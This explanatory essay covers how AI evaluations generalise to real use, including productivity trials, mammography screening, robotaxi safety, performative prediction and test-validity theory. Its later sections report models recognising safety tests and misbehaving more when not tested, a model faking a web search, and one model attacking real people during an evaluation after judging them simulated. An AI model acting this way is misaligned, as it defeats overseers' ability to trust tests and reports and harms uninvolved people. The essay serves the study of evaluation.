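Suppose AI cuts the time for half of a developer's tasks from 10 hours to 2, and the other half take 10 hours with or without it. AI then reduces the average time by 40%, but if the developer submits only tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial finds no effect. METR therefore thinks the true saving is probably larger than its estimates. The routines around the tools had changed so much that the first trial's method no longer worked.

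Asking people directly is easier than running a trial but less reliable. In a survey by METR (2026), the median participant reported that AI had made them three times as fast. Such reports call for caution because the developers in the first trial were wrong even about the direction of the effect.

### From code to finished software

When programmers write code faster, users do not necessarily get more software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The study compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work alone.

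| What the researchers counted | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions made available to users) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. The researchers also found that the number of new apps had grown across four app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch had not increased.

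Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines what the previous stage produced with further human work. A simplified version for two inputs is

output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the supply of code and H the human work of reviewing and releasing it, both equal to 1 before AI. The exponent −3 corresponds to their estimate of how poorly one input substitutes for the other. The equal weights are only for illustration. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output rises by 24%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%, because people would still have to review it. Doubling both inputs would double the output.

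The study was not a randomised trial, so developers may have adopted AI just as they were starting a busy period. The researchers checked for this, for example by applying the same method to coding tools without AI. They could also compare their estimates for the oldest tools with those from a field experiment. They could measure software quality only indirectly, and they did not cover software that companies use internally.

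In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) followed 718 companies as they adopted AI at different times and found a similar pattern. Coding agents increased lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%. The number of finished tasks did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and reviewers asked for revisions to a larger share of the code.

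If human review limits output, a company may gain more by reorganising the work than by buying a better model. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies, reports that the most valuable uses often involved changing people's roles and workplaces. This finding fits the two larger studies, but Anthropic sells its models to the companies it studied.

### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

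A Swedish trial tested a whole screening procedure, with better results. Sweden usually invites women for a mammogram every 18 months to two years, and two radiologists normally read each one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared this routine with one that included AI.

The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* describes the design. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of the two procedures. In the AI group, software decided whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and helped them detect cancers. HealthDay (2026) and Diagnostic Imaging (2026) report the main results.

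| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Sensitivity in extremely dense breasts | 71.1% | 60.0% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An *interval cancer* is one diagnosed after a clear screening but before the next is due. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, earlier results from the trial showed that AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44% and increased the number of cancers found at screening by 29%.

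The interval cancers are the most valuable evidence. Screening could find more cancers without helping anyone, because some grow too slowly to ever cause harm. The sensitivity figure does not rule this out. Under the standard procedure, screening found about 74 of every 100 cancers, and the other 26 appeared later. If AI found 29% more at screening and the same 26 still appeared later, sensitivity would rise to 79%, even if all the extra cancers were harmless. Interval cancers are found largely because women develop symptoms, so detecting harmless tumours at screening does not reduce their number.

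The trial was designed to show *non-inferiority*, meaning that the new procedure is not worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance, and it did. Some reports, such as ecancer's, went further and said that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference of 11, and chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 13. The trial is therefore evidence that AI did not make screening less safe, but it does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers. ecancer also reports that women in the AI group had fewer aggressive and advanced cancers in the two years after screening, which is encouraging but based on even smaller numbers.

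Several features of the study's design support a claim about how the software performs in practice. The women were ordinary participants in a screening programme, and the study compared screening with the software to the programme's existing procedure. Radiologists worked with the software on real cases, so any tendency to trust it too much or ignore it affected the results. The researchers also tracked which women later developed cancer, instead of judging the software only by what radiologists saw at the time.

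The result is less informative about places with different routines. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so a hospital using a similar procedure would have no second reading to save and would be adding software to the work of one reader.

The contrast with the chatbot study suggests one reason why AI helps in some settings and not others. The screening software received the complete image, and trained readers used its output in a fixed procedure. Chatbot users had to decide which symptoms to mention and which suggestions to believe. This is only a plausible explanation, since the studies also differed in task and type of AI.

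### Driverless cars at a road closure

Even a good result for a whole system may hide a weakness in unusual conditions. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026). Because the taxis drove on public roads among other drivers, this figure is much closer to a test of the whole system than a laboratory score would be.

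In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries, and it paused driverless freeway rides across the country.

These facts are compatible because such miles, like the rare storms in the weather example, barely affect the average. Even if closures made up one mile in 100,000 and the cars were 100 times as likely as a human driver to crash there, including those miles would only lower the reduction from 82.0% to 81.9%. The November failures would not have changed the figure, since it counts injury crashes and nobody was hurt.

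The average is still good evidence that the cars prevent injuries on the roads where they usually drive, but it is weak evidence about their safety on a closed freeway, where driving safely depends on understanding what police officers and road workers want drivers to do. The company and the regulator could keep the cars off freeways, which would reduce that risk without changing the model.

### Is safety a property of the model?

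Engineers who study accidents in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries would treat that restriction as part of the system's safety. In their field, *system safety*, safety depends on how all the parts of a system work together, including operators, managers and rules. Dobbe (2025) applies this approach to AI in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, drawing mainly on Nancy Leveson, one of its pioneers.

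Leveson distinguishes safety from reliability, which in engineering means that a component consistently does what its specification requires. Dobbe uses this distinction to argue that a reliable component is not enough for safety. For example, an accurate face-recognition system can work as specified while someone uses it to persecute a minority. Dobbe also argues that a system can be safe even if a component is unreliable. Airlines can safely use imperfect AI weather forecasts because crews receive new measurements during the flight and pilots train for sudden changes in the weather. Dobbe concludes that a claim about a model's safety is meaningless until someone specifies the system in which the model will work.

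Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, reach a similar conclusion from past disasters. When Boeing added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX-8 airliner, it argued to regulators that the subsystem's record in a military tanker was enough to show it was safe. But the subsystem worked differently in the airliner, and Boeing did not tell pilots about key differences. Fatal accidents followed, and airlines could not fly the aircraft for more than a year. This is a more serious form of the portability trap. The tanker record was genuine, but it came from a different aircraft with different crews.

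Kroll and colleagues accept that developers should test models for accuracy, bias and robustness, but they object to treating good results as proof of safety. They also point out that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification, because specifications rest on assumptions about how people will use the system.

The argument is convincing as a description of what safety means, but it sets no practical limit on what evaluators should study. A system that includes managers, incentives and the law has no obvious boundary, and nobody can run a trial of all of it. Selbst and colleagues more modestly propose including at least one social element, such as the judge who reads the score, along with the technical ones. Dobbe's second claim also has limits. Pilots can correct a bad forecast because they have other information and time to act. Many users of medical chatbots have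 neither, so the model's own reliability matters more for them.

### The case for testing the model alone

Testing a model alone is quicker and cheaper than running a trial. A developer can run a 236-question examination on every new version and compare the results directly with those of other models. METR's first trial took nearly 500 hours of skilled work, and payments to developers alone came to about $74,000, at $150 an hour. The Swedish trial began in 2021, and its full results appeared in 2026. By the time the results of a language model trial appear, many users have moved on to a newer model, so the trial's external validity over time may be poor.

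Component tests also help find the cause of a failure. Because Bean and colleagues had tested the models alone on the full scenarios, they could tell that most of the missing diagnoses were lost in the conversation. But the models alone chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time, so better conversation would not have been enough there.

Better models can also produce better results for the people who use them. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly gave participants one of two Anthropic models and asked them to make a program run faster. People with the newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. This was a small pilot on one task with an automatic measure of success, so it was more like a benchmark than most research is. But Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern in ordinary work,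 where early autocomplete tools increased releases by 10% and all three generations of tools together increased them by 30%.

These results resemble those for new populations, where rankings carried over better than scores. A better component often improves the system, but its score does not predict by how much. In the chatbot study, a model's score did not even predict whether people would do better with the model than without it. That study compared only three models, so it cannot show whether models with higher examination scores generally help users more.

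Component tests are therefore useful for rejecting weak models and choosing between promising ones before a trial. The amount of further testing needed depends on the stakes and on how much people have to do between the model's output and the result. A program that sorts photographs for its owner needs little further testing, while a medical chatbot needs tests with real users. Such tests need not be expensive. Bean and colleagues paid their 1,298 participants £2.25 each, which came to less than £3,000.

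Organisations also need to reconsider the evidence when they keep the same model but change the procedure. If a Swedish screening programme assigned only one radiologist to each mammogram, including those the software flagged as suspicious, the trial would no longer be evidence that its screening was as safe as before.

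## When predictions change outcomes and models recognise tests

Many things change when people measure or predict them, unlike a tumour on a mammogram, which stays the same whether or not software examines the image. A borrower with a high risk score may have to pay a higher interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay, and a language model may behave differently if it recognises that a conversation is a test.

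Social scientists call a measurement *reactive* if taking it changes what it measures. Campbell and Stanley listed a reactive effect of testing among the threats to external validity. Suppose a school sets a writing test before it introduces feedback software. Pupils learn from the test where they are weak, so they pay more attention to the software's comments. The school may correctly measure the software's effect on its own pupils, but a school that skips the test may see a smaller effect.

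### Predictions that affect the outcome

The expected error R(f) of earlier sections is an average over a fixed population. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, drop that assumption. They write D(θ) for the distribution of features and outcomes that results when people act on a model with parameters θ. The model's *performative risk* is its average loss on that distribution:

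PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z is drawn from D(θ)

Z is a single case, with its features and outcome. A change in θ now changes both the predictions and the cases.

Suppose a bank sets interest rates according to predicted risk, and in one group of borrowers

share who default = 6% + 0.4 × predicted share

At first the bank charges everyone its lowest rate, as if there were no risk, and 6% default. A model trained on these loans predicts 6%. The bank raises its rates to match, and 8.4% default. Retraining raises the prediction to 8.4%, and repeating the cycle raises it to 9.4%, then 9.7%, approaching 10%. A model that predicts 10% is *performatively stable*, because exactly 10% of borrowers then default and retraining returns the same model. It is perfectly calibrated, although the default rate has risen from 6% to 10%.

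A *performatively optimal* model is the one with the lowest performative risk, and it may not be stable. With squared error, the stable model's risk is 0.09. A model that predicts 0% has a risk of 0.06, because cheap loans keep defaults at 6%. In a riskier group, where the share who default is 50% + 0.4 × the predicted share, the stable prediction is 83% and its risk is 0.14. Predicting that everyone will default lowers the risk to 0.10, because the resulting interest rates push 90% of borrowers into default. Minimising performative risk therefore favours outcomes that are easy to predict, whether or not they are good for anyone.

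Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε limits how far the distribution of cases can shift for each unit of change in the parameters, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss function, and β limits how fast the loss function's slope changes with the parameters or the data. Retraining settles if people react weakly enough to the model, compared with how steeply the loss rises away from the best parameters. In the bank example ε is 0.4 and γ/β is 1, so each round of retraining shrinks the remaining gap to 40% of its previous size. When reactions are weak, the stable model is also close to the optimal one.

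Stronger reactions can prevent retraining from settling. Suppose a navigation app predicts a jam on a bridge, and every driver believes it and takes another route, so the bridge stays clear. The retrained app then predicts a clear bridge, so everyone takes it and causes a jam. The theorem is also hard to apply, because developers rarely know ε and the loss functions of neural networks generally lack the required curvature.

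### A harmful model with a rising AUC

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to spare dying cancer patients the side effects of unnecessary radiotherapy. The hospital has treated everyone but now plans to treat only patients with a good chance of surviving six months. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these are the patients the treatment would have helped.

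The table shows how this could look with 100 patients in each group, if radiotherapy has no effect on survival with slow-growing tumours.

| | Hospital treats everyone | Hospital follows the model |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours: alive after six months | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing tumours: alive after six months | 40 | 20 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die, yet the AUC rises because the survival gap between the two groups has widened. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that this can happen without extreme treatment effects, and that the AUC can rise by more than 0.1. Doctors use predictions in this way. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, for example, is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile.

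The AUC can also fall because a model helps patients. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that many medical predictions are meant to prevent the outcome they forecast. If doctors give effective drugs to the patients with the highest predicted risk of a heart attack, those patients have fewer heart attacks, and their outcomes become more like those of other patients. A hospital that relied on the AUC might withdraw this model and keep the harmful one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this effect could partly explain low scores such as those of the first Epic sepsis model, but they do not test the idea.

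Calibration is more informative. The cancer model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, but only 20% did. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model calibrated on past data stays calibrated only if following it changes no outcomes. A loss of calibration is therefore a warning that the model may be changing outcomes, but staff may blame it on a change in the patients and retrain the model. The new model predicts 20%, the hospital continues to withhold treatment, and 20% survive. This model is performatively stable and perfectly calibrated, so comparing its predictions with later outcomes will never reveal the extra deaths.

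The theorems cover a simple case with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. In that case, someone who knows the old policy can work out from the change in AUC whether the model helped. The AUC alone is not enough, because the same rise would mean the model had helped if the hospital had previously treated no one.

### How to detect the harm

Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider the best test to be a cluster-randomised trial, in which researchers randomly choose which clinicians can use the model. Comparing outcomes before and after a hospital adopts the model is cheaper, but other policies may have changed in the meantime.

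Developers can also build a model that predicts each patient's outcome with and without treatment. In the example, it would predict that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive with treatment and 20% without it, and that 60% of those with slow-growing tumours survive either way. The hospital would then treat the fast-growing tumours, reversing its policy. But this model cannot be built from the hospital's old records alone, because they contain no untreated patients, which is the overlap problem again. The hospital would need results from a trial, or records from places that treated similar patients differently.

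### Feedback loops and people who adapt

Language models are part of a documented feedback loop in which people publish text that models have written, and developers collect it from the web to train new models. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) cites several studies from 2024 which found that repeated training on generated text can make models lose part of the original variety or degrade in other ways, a problem known as "model collapse".

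Variety can disappear by chance when models are trained on generated text. Suppose one document in 1,000 uses a certain dialect, and a model that reproduces this share perfectly writes 1,000 documents. The chance that none of them uses the dialect is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. If that happens, a model trained only on those documents cannot learn the dialect, and neither can its successors unless new human writing reintroduces it. A review of later work, also called *Performative Prediction* (2023), reports a proof that this kind of retraining stabilises if generated text makes up a small enough part of the new data.

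People can also change their behaviour to get a better score. Perdomo and colleagues simulated this with real credit records and invented responses. Applicants in the simulation could alter some features, such as their number of open credit lines, but not others, such as age. Altering a feature did not affect whether they repaid. Suppose the bank gives a feature a weight of w, and changing it by an amount d costs the applicant d²/(2ε). The net gain

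w × d − d²/(2ε)

is largest at d = εw, so people alter a feature more if the bank gives it more weight.

Every applicant in this simulation shifts a feature by the same amount, so their ranking on that feature stays the same and the bank can largely compensate by moving its threshold. Real applicants differ in what they know about the score and how easily they can alter their records, so an applicant who opens two extra credit lines may overtake someone equally likely to repay.

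People who act to raise their score sometimes also improve the outcome it predicts. An applicant who pays off a debt, for example, may become more likely to repay the next loan. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) surveys models of how people respond to a score. Most of these models start from what each person wants and how much effort or money a change would take. Performative prediction assumes only that small changes in the predictive model produce small changes in the data, which makes it more general but less useful for predicting who will adapt.

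### When a model recognises a test

A safety test supports a claim about ordinary use only if the model behaves similarly in both. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of the conversations that it takes for tests and 2% of the others. It recognises 95% of tests and mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests. Its rates of misbehaviour are then

in tests: 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2% ≈ 0.2%

in use: 0.05 × 0.1% + 0.95 × 2% ≈ 1.9%

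More test conversations would give a more precise estimate of the 0.2%, but it would still be far from 1.9%.

The ability to recognise tests, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, is now common. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), summarises tests the institute ran on models before their release. In 96% of runs of one test, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), reports the same figure.

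In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers collected GPT-5.2's responses from several well-known tests and from ordinary ChatGPT conversations. They asked separate copies of the model to judge which responses came from tests, and searched its written reasoning for remarks about being tested or about how others might check its work.

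| | Tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test when asked | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning mentions being in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Reasoning discusses the oversight process | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |

The judgments mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. The first row shows only that the model can recognise a test when asked, and it might not do so while working on a task.

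A model may also detect a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six models with downloadable weights, using a *probe*, a simple formula applied to a model's internal activity, to distinguish test questions from ordinary conversations. At the best layer of each model, the probe's AUC was above 0.7. But at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test questions showed no sign of suspicion, and the probe's score hardly correlated with what the model wrote. The test questions also differed from ordinary conversations in style and subject, so the probe may have partly detected those differences.

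### Does recognition change behaviour?

A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would. To find out whether recognising a test affects behaviour, researchers alter signs of recognition, for example by editing the model's written reasoning, and see whether the behaviour changes. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments with conflicting results. Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing thoughts about a test changed how often models acted covertly, while Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on the answers of models with downloadable weights. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study that compared how often 25 models complied with requests when they appeared to be observed and when they did not. The difference, called the "compliance gap", was more than 1% in only five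 models.

Editing a model's reasoning to remove mentions of a test may leave its internal recognition of the test intact. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models trained to use a certain programming notation more often in tests. After they removed every detected mention of a test from one model's reasoning, it still used the notation more often in tests than in ordinary use, by 7 percentage points. In a smaller model the gap was 65 points. Developers had deliberately trained these models to react to tests, so the result shows only that this can happen.

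Other experiments weaken the internal signal itself. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, which says that suppressing one signal associated with tests moderately increased misaligned behaviour. Random changes had much smaller effects, so it is less likely that the intervention had just damaged the model. But suppressing other signals associated with tests also had much smaller effects, so the result depends on which signal researchers choose. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports a similar result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more when Anthropic suppressed a signal for fake or suspicious content. That signal might also make a model more cautious in real conversations, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of recognising a test.

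*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separated two kinds of remark by the model Qwen3-32B on a set of safety questions. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it wrote that the user was testing its ability than when it wrote that the user was testing its boundaries. A study that counted both as evaluation awareness could find almost no overall effect, because opposite effects can cancel out in an average.

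The evidence therefore does not support a single correction to test scores. Anthropic reported that recognising a test appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2. The blogger cheema objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that the company gives little or no indication of how much behaviour changed or in which direction. That information matters when a newer model gets better results. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the AI Security Institute disagree about whether newer models did better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation.

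A model can also mistake reality for a test. During a security evaluation at the institute in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model appears to think nothing is real.

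### Testing on past conversations

Evaluators can try to make tests harder for models to recognise, but realistic details may not be enough. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that recognition depended on whether the task was plausible rather than how realistic the scenario was.

Williams and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. An automated grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers compared the rates with those after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. On all three measures in the table above, the results from simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those from real ones.

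For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time. On the subset that OpenAI's usual tests also covered, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those tests. But for GPT-5.4 it was no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Its largest error was in forecasting how often a model would use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2.

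Old conversations come from people who were talking to the old model, and users may ask a new model for different things, a weakness that the theory of performative prediction helps explain. Williams and colleagues estimated how much such changes mattered by running GPT-5.4 on both old and new conversations. Most of their largest errors came from technical differences between the simulation and the real service. Without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. However, the models were fairly similar, and a much more capable model could change how people use it far more.

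Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and websites that change. The researchers had another language model imitate the responses of the agent's tools, so that the agent could not cause real damage. At first, a model asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model had access to the original code and records of past responses, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

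Outside evaluators rarely have access to users' conversations with a company's models, so Williams and colleagues tested a substitute, WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They still correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often in 63.9% of comparisons.

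Very rare failures remain difficult to find. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of including one. Evaluators can include a larger share of risky conversations and then reweight the results, but this works only if the old conversations contain the kind of situation that causes the failure. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) found in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that none of 19 recent studies of behaviour such as escaping human control had high external validity. They think high external validity may be impossible to achieve for the most dangerous abilities, since responsible researchers cannot recreate the real conditions.

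## How validity is argued for and checked

Uuk and colleagues judged that none of 19 studies had high external validity. They took their standard from the theory of psychological testing, where researchers still disagree about what validity is.

### Does validity belong to the test or the interpretation?

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Concept of Validity* (2004) that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer meets both conditions, because temperature exists and a higher temperature makes the mercury expand.

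Hathcoat (2013), in *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment*, explains that this definition makes validity a matter of fact, so a test can be valid before anyone has evidence for it, or invalid despite plenty of apparent support. Correlations with other tests are not enough to establish validity, because they do not show what produces the answers. Researchers need a theory of how people arrive at their answers. For example, one test asks children which way a loaded balance scale will tip. Psychologists have theories about the strategies children use at different ages, and each strategy leads to mistakes on particular items, so a child's mistakes are evidence of which strategy the child used.

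Messick instead placed validity in the interpretation of a score, as does Kane (2013) in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*. Kane's argument-based approach involves setting out the inferences that lead from a score to a conclusion or decision, then examining each one. Hathcoat gives the example of 20 questions on statistical hypothesis testing. A lecturer who wants the scores to show what students learned on a course can compare the questions with the course's objectives. Reading the same scores as a measure of aptitude for statistics requires much stronger evidence. On this view, validity is a matter of degree and includes the consequences of using the scores. Borsboom and colleagues treat consequences as a separate question, since an accurate test can still do harm. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, also argues that "validity"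 has covered two incompatible concerns: what scores mean and whether a particular use has enough support.

The two views require different evidence for an AI evaluation. Under the causal definition, a company that says its benchmark measures reasoning has to say what reasoning in a model consists of and show that it produces the scores. The company could change the names and numbers in the questions, which should have little effect on the scores of a model that works out the answers but a large effect on those of a model that recalls them. Under Kane's approach, a company that only wants to predict which model will answer more customers' questions correctly can test that prediction directly, without a theory of reasoning.

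Hathcoat notes that someone who follows Kane can still adopt the causal claim as one interpretation to test. The argument-based approach is therefore more practical for most claims about AI. But anyone who says that a score shows reasoning is claiming that reasoning caused the score, and needs the kind of evidence Borsboom and colleagues require.

### An argument in four steps

Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt the argument-based approach to benchmarks. They write the argument as

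M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, A is a set of conditions, and I is the inference. The symbol ∧ means "and". The scores support the inference only together with the conditions. Their procedure has four steps:

1. State the inference, including what it covers.
2. List the conditions that would make it follow from the scores.
3. Gather evidence for and against each condition.
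4. Narrow the claim to what the evidence supports.

Each added condition can weaken the argument, even one that is probably true. If five independent conditions each have a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If they are not independent, that chance could be as low as 50%. When a condition fails, the claim may still be true, but the scores no longer establish it.

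Freiesleben and Zezulka group the conditions into five kinds, which support increasingly ambitious claims.

| Kind of validity | What has to hold | What people can then infer |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | The three statistical conditions for held-out data | A model's expected error on this benchmark |
| External | Results carry over to related datasets and metrics | Its performance on other relevant benchmarks |
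| Content | The problem, data and metric represent the task | Its performance on the task in general |
| Consequential | The metric reflects the costs and benefits of decisions, and the task matches the application | Its usefulness in that application |
| Auxiliary | The models are varied enough, and the data include all relevant predictors | The best performance that anyone could achieve |

Their "internal validity" is narrower than the sense used here, which also includes content. The order is not strict. For example, a hospital that will use a model for one well-defined task may care little about other benchmarks.

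### Are life outcomes unpredictable?

Freiesleben and Zezulka apply the procedure to the Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 competition in sociology. It drew on a survey that had followed more than 4,200 American families for 15 years and interviewed them six times. Entrants used the data to predict six outcomes when the children were 15, such as their school grades and whether the household had suffered material hardship. The score was

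1 − (model's squared error / squared error from always predicting the training average)

so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the average. Among 160 entries, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for lay-offs. A score of 0.19 means that the typical error was only about 10% smaller than with the average, since √0.81 = 0.9.

Some researchers wondered whether life outcomes are fundamentally unpredictable. The best entry's error can be divided into three parts:

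error = shortfall of the model + effect of missing predictors + error that nobody could avoid

The competition measured only the total, but the claim is about the last part.

The statistical conditions held fairly well. The outcomes used for the final scores were not public, so entrants could not train on them. But the sample was small enough for luck to affect the ranking. When researchers repeatedly resampled the test data, the top entry for predicting grades changed more than half the time. This would undermine a claim about which method was best, but not the finding that all of them did badly.

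The low scores in the challenge may be less informative about other people and ages, because the families came from large cities and were poorer and more marginalised than the general population, and because adolescence is a volatile time. A later study predicted hourly wages at ages 40 to 50 with a score of 0.53 on the same metric, although total income and employment remained hard to predict.

The auxiliary conditions are the weakest part of the argument. The entries covered the main modelling approaches of the time, but the data had 12,942 features, about three for every family, so even the best entry may have fallen well short of the best possible model. Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the children and their families, mainly where grade predictions had been wrong. Some survey answers were too coarse or contained recording errors. One girl who did better than predicted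 had strong support from people outside her immediate family, which the survey had not asked about. Other children's lives had changed after the survey in ways that no earlier survey could have recorded.

Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that many life events can be predicted better than chance, but that predictions are likely to remain poor overall, especially for young and marginalised people. They add that simple models with a few variables often do about as well as complex ones. This narrower claim fits the evidence. The original claim was much harder to support, because one accurate model could refute it, and better data might still help even after many models had performed poorly.

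### Two frameworks for AI evaluations

Wallach, Desai and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that evaluating generative AI is a problem of social science measurement, and they describe four levels of it. The *background concept* is everything people might mean by a term. The *systematised concept* is an explicit definition that connects the term to things people can observe. The *measurement instruments* are the procedures for observing them, such as instructions for human raters, and the *measurements* are the results.

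Wallach and colleagues use the example of text that demeans social groups. The background concept includes every group and every way of demeaning it. A team might systematise it as a count of particular patterns, such as comparing a group to animals, then write instructions for raters to find them. In their own work in industry, Wallach and colleagues used this kind of review and found a missing pattern, which was calling people with disabilities "inspirational". People from the affected groups can discuss such a definition without understanding the software. Wallach and colleagues think that AI researchers too often go straight from a vague concept to an instrument, which hides these choices.

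Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, start from the claim that someone wants to make about a model. Suppose a model does well on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. One person might conclude that it can solve textbook linear algebra questions, and another that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. The claim about linear algebra concerns a *criterion*, which people can measure directly, while expert-level reasoning is a *construct*, which they can't. Supporting the claim about reasoning from the Olympiad results therefore takes much more evidence.

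The frameworks suit different people. The four levels help a team designing a new evaluation decide what to measure. Someone reading a published score can't change the benchmark, but can choose a claim that the score supports. Salaudeen and colleagues object that work on validity often concentrates on designing better measurements, which can lead people to dismiss a flawed score. For example, olympiad problems may be a poor measure of reasoning but still be good evidence for a more modest claim.

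### Does GSM8K measure reasoning?

The developers of GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics word problems, described it as useful for probing informal reasoning. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) assess the benchmark's design in detail in *Measuring what Matters*, and their observations supply much of the evidence needed for the claim-centred framework.

| Question | Claim: the model can solve new school word problems | Claim: the model can reason |
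|---|---|---|
| Do the items cover what the claim is about? | Largely. The problems are varied, and people checked them. | No. They cover only word problems that need basic arithmetic. |
| Does the score reflect that ability and little else? | Mostly. Reading and arithmetic are part of the task. | Doubtful. A model can fail through poor reading or arithmetic, or succeed by recalling an answer. |
| Does it agree with a trusted measure? | Developers can check it against new problems. | There is no generally accepted measure to check it against. |
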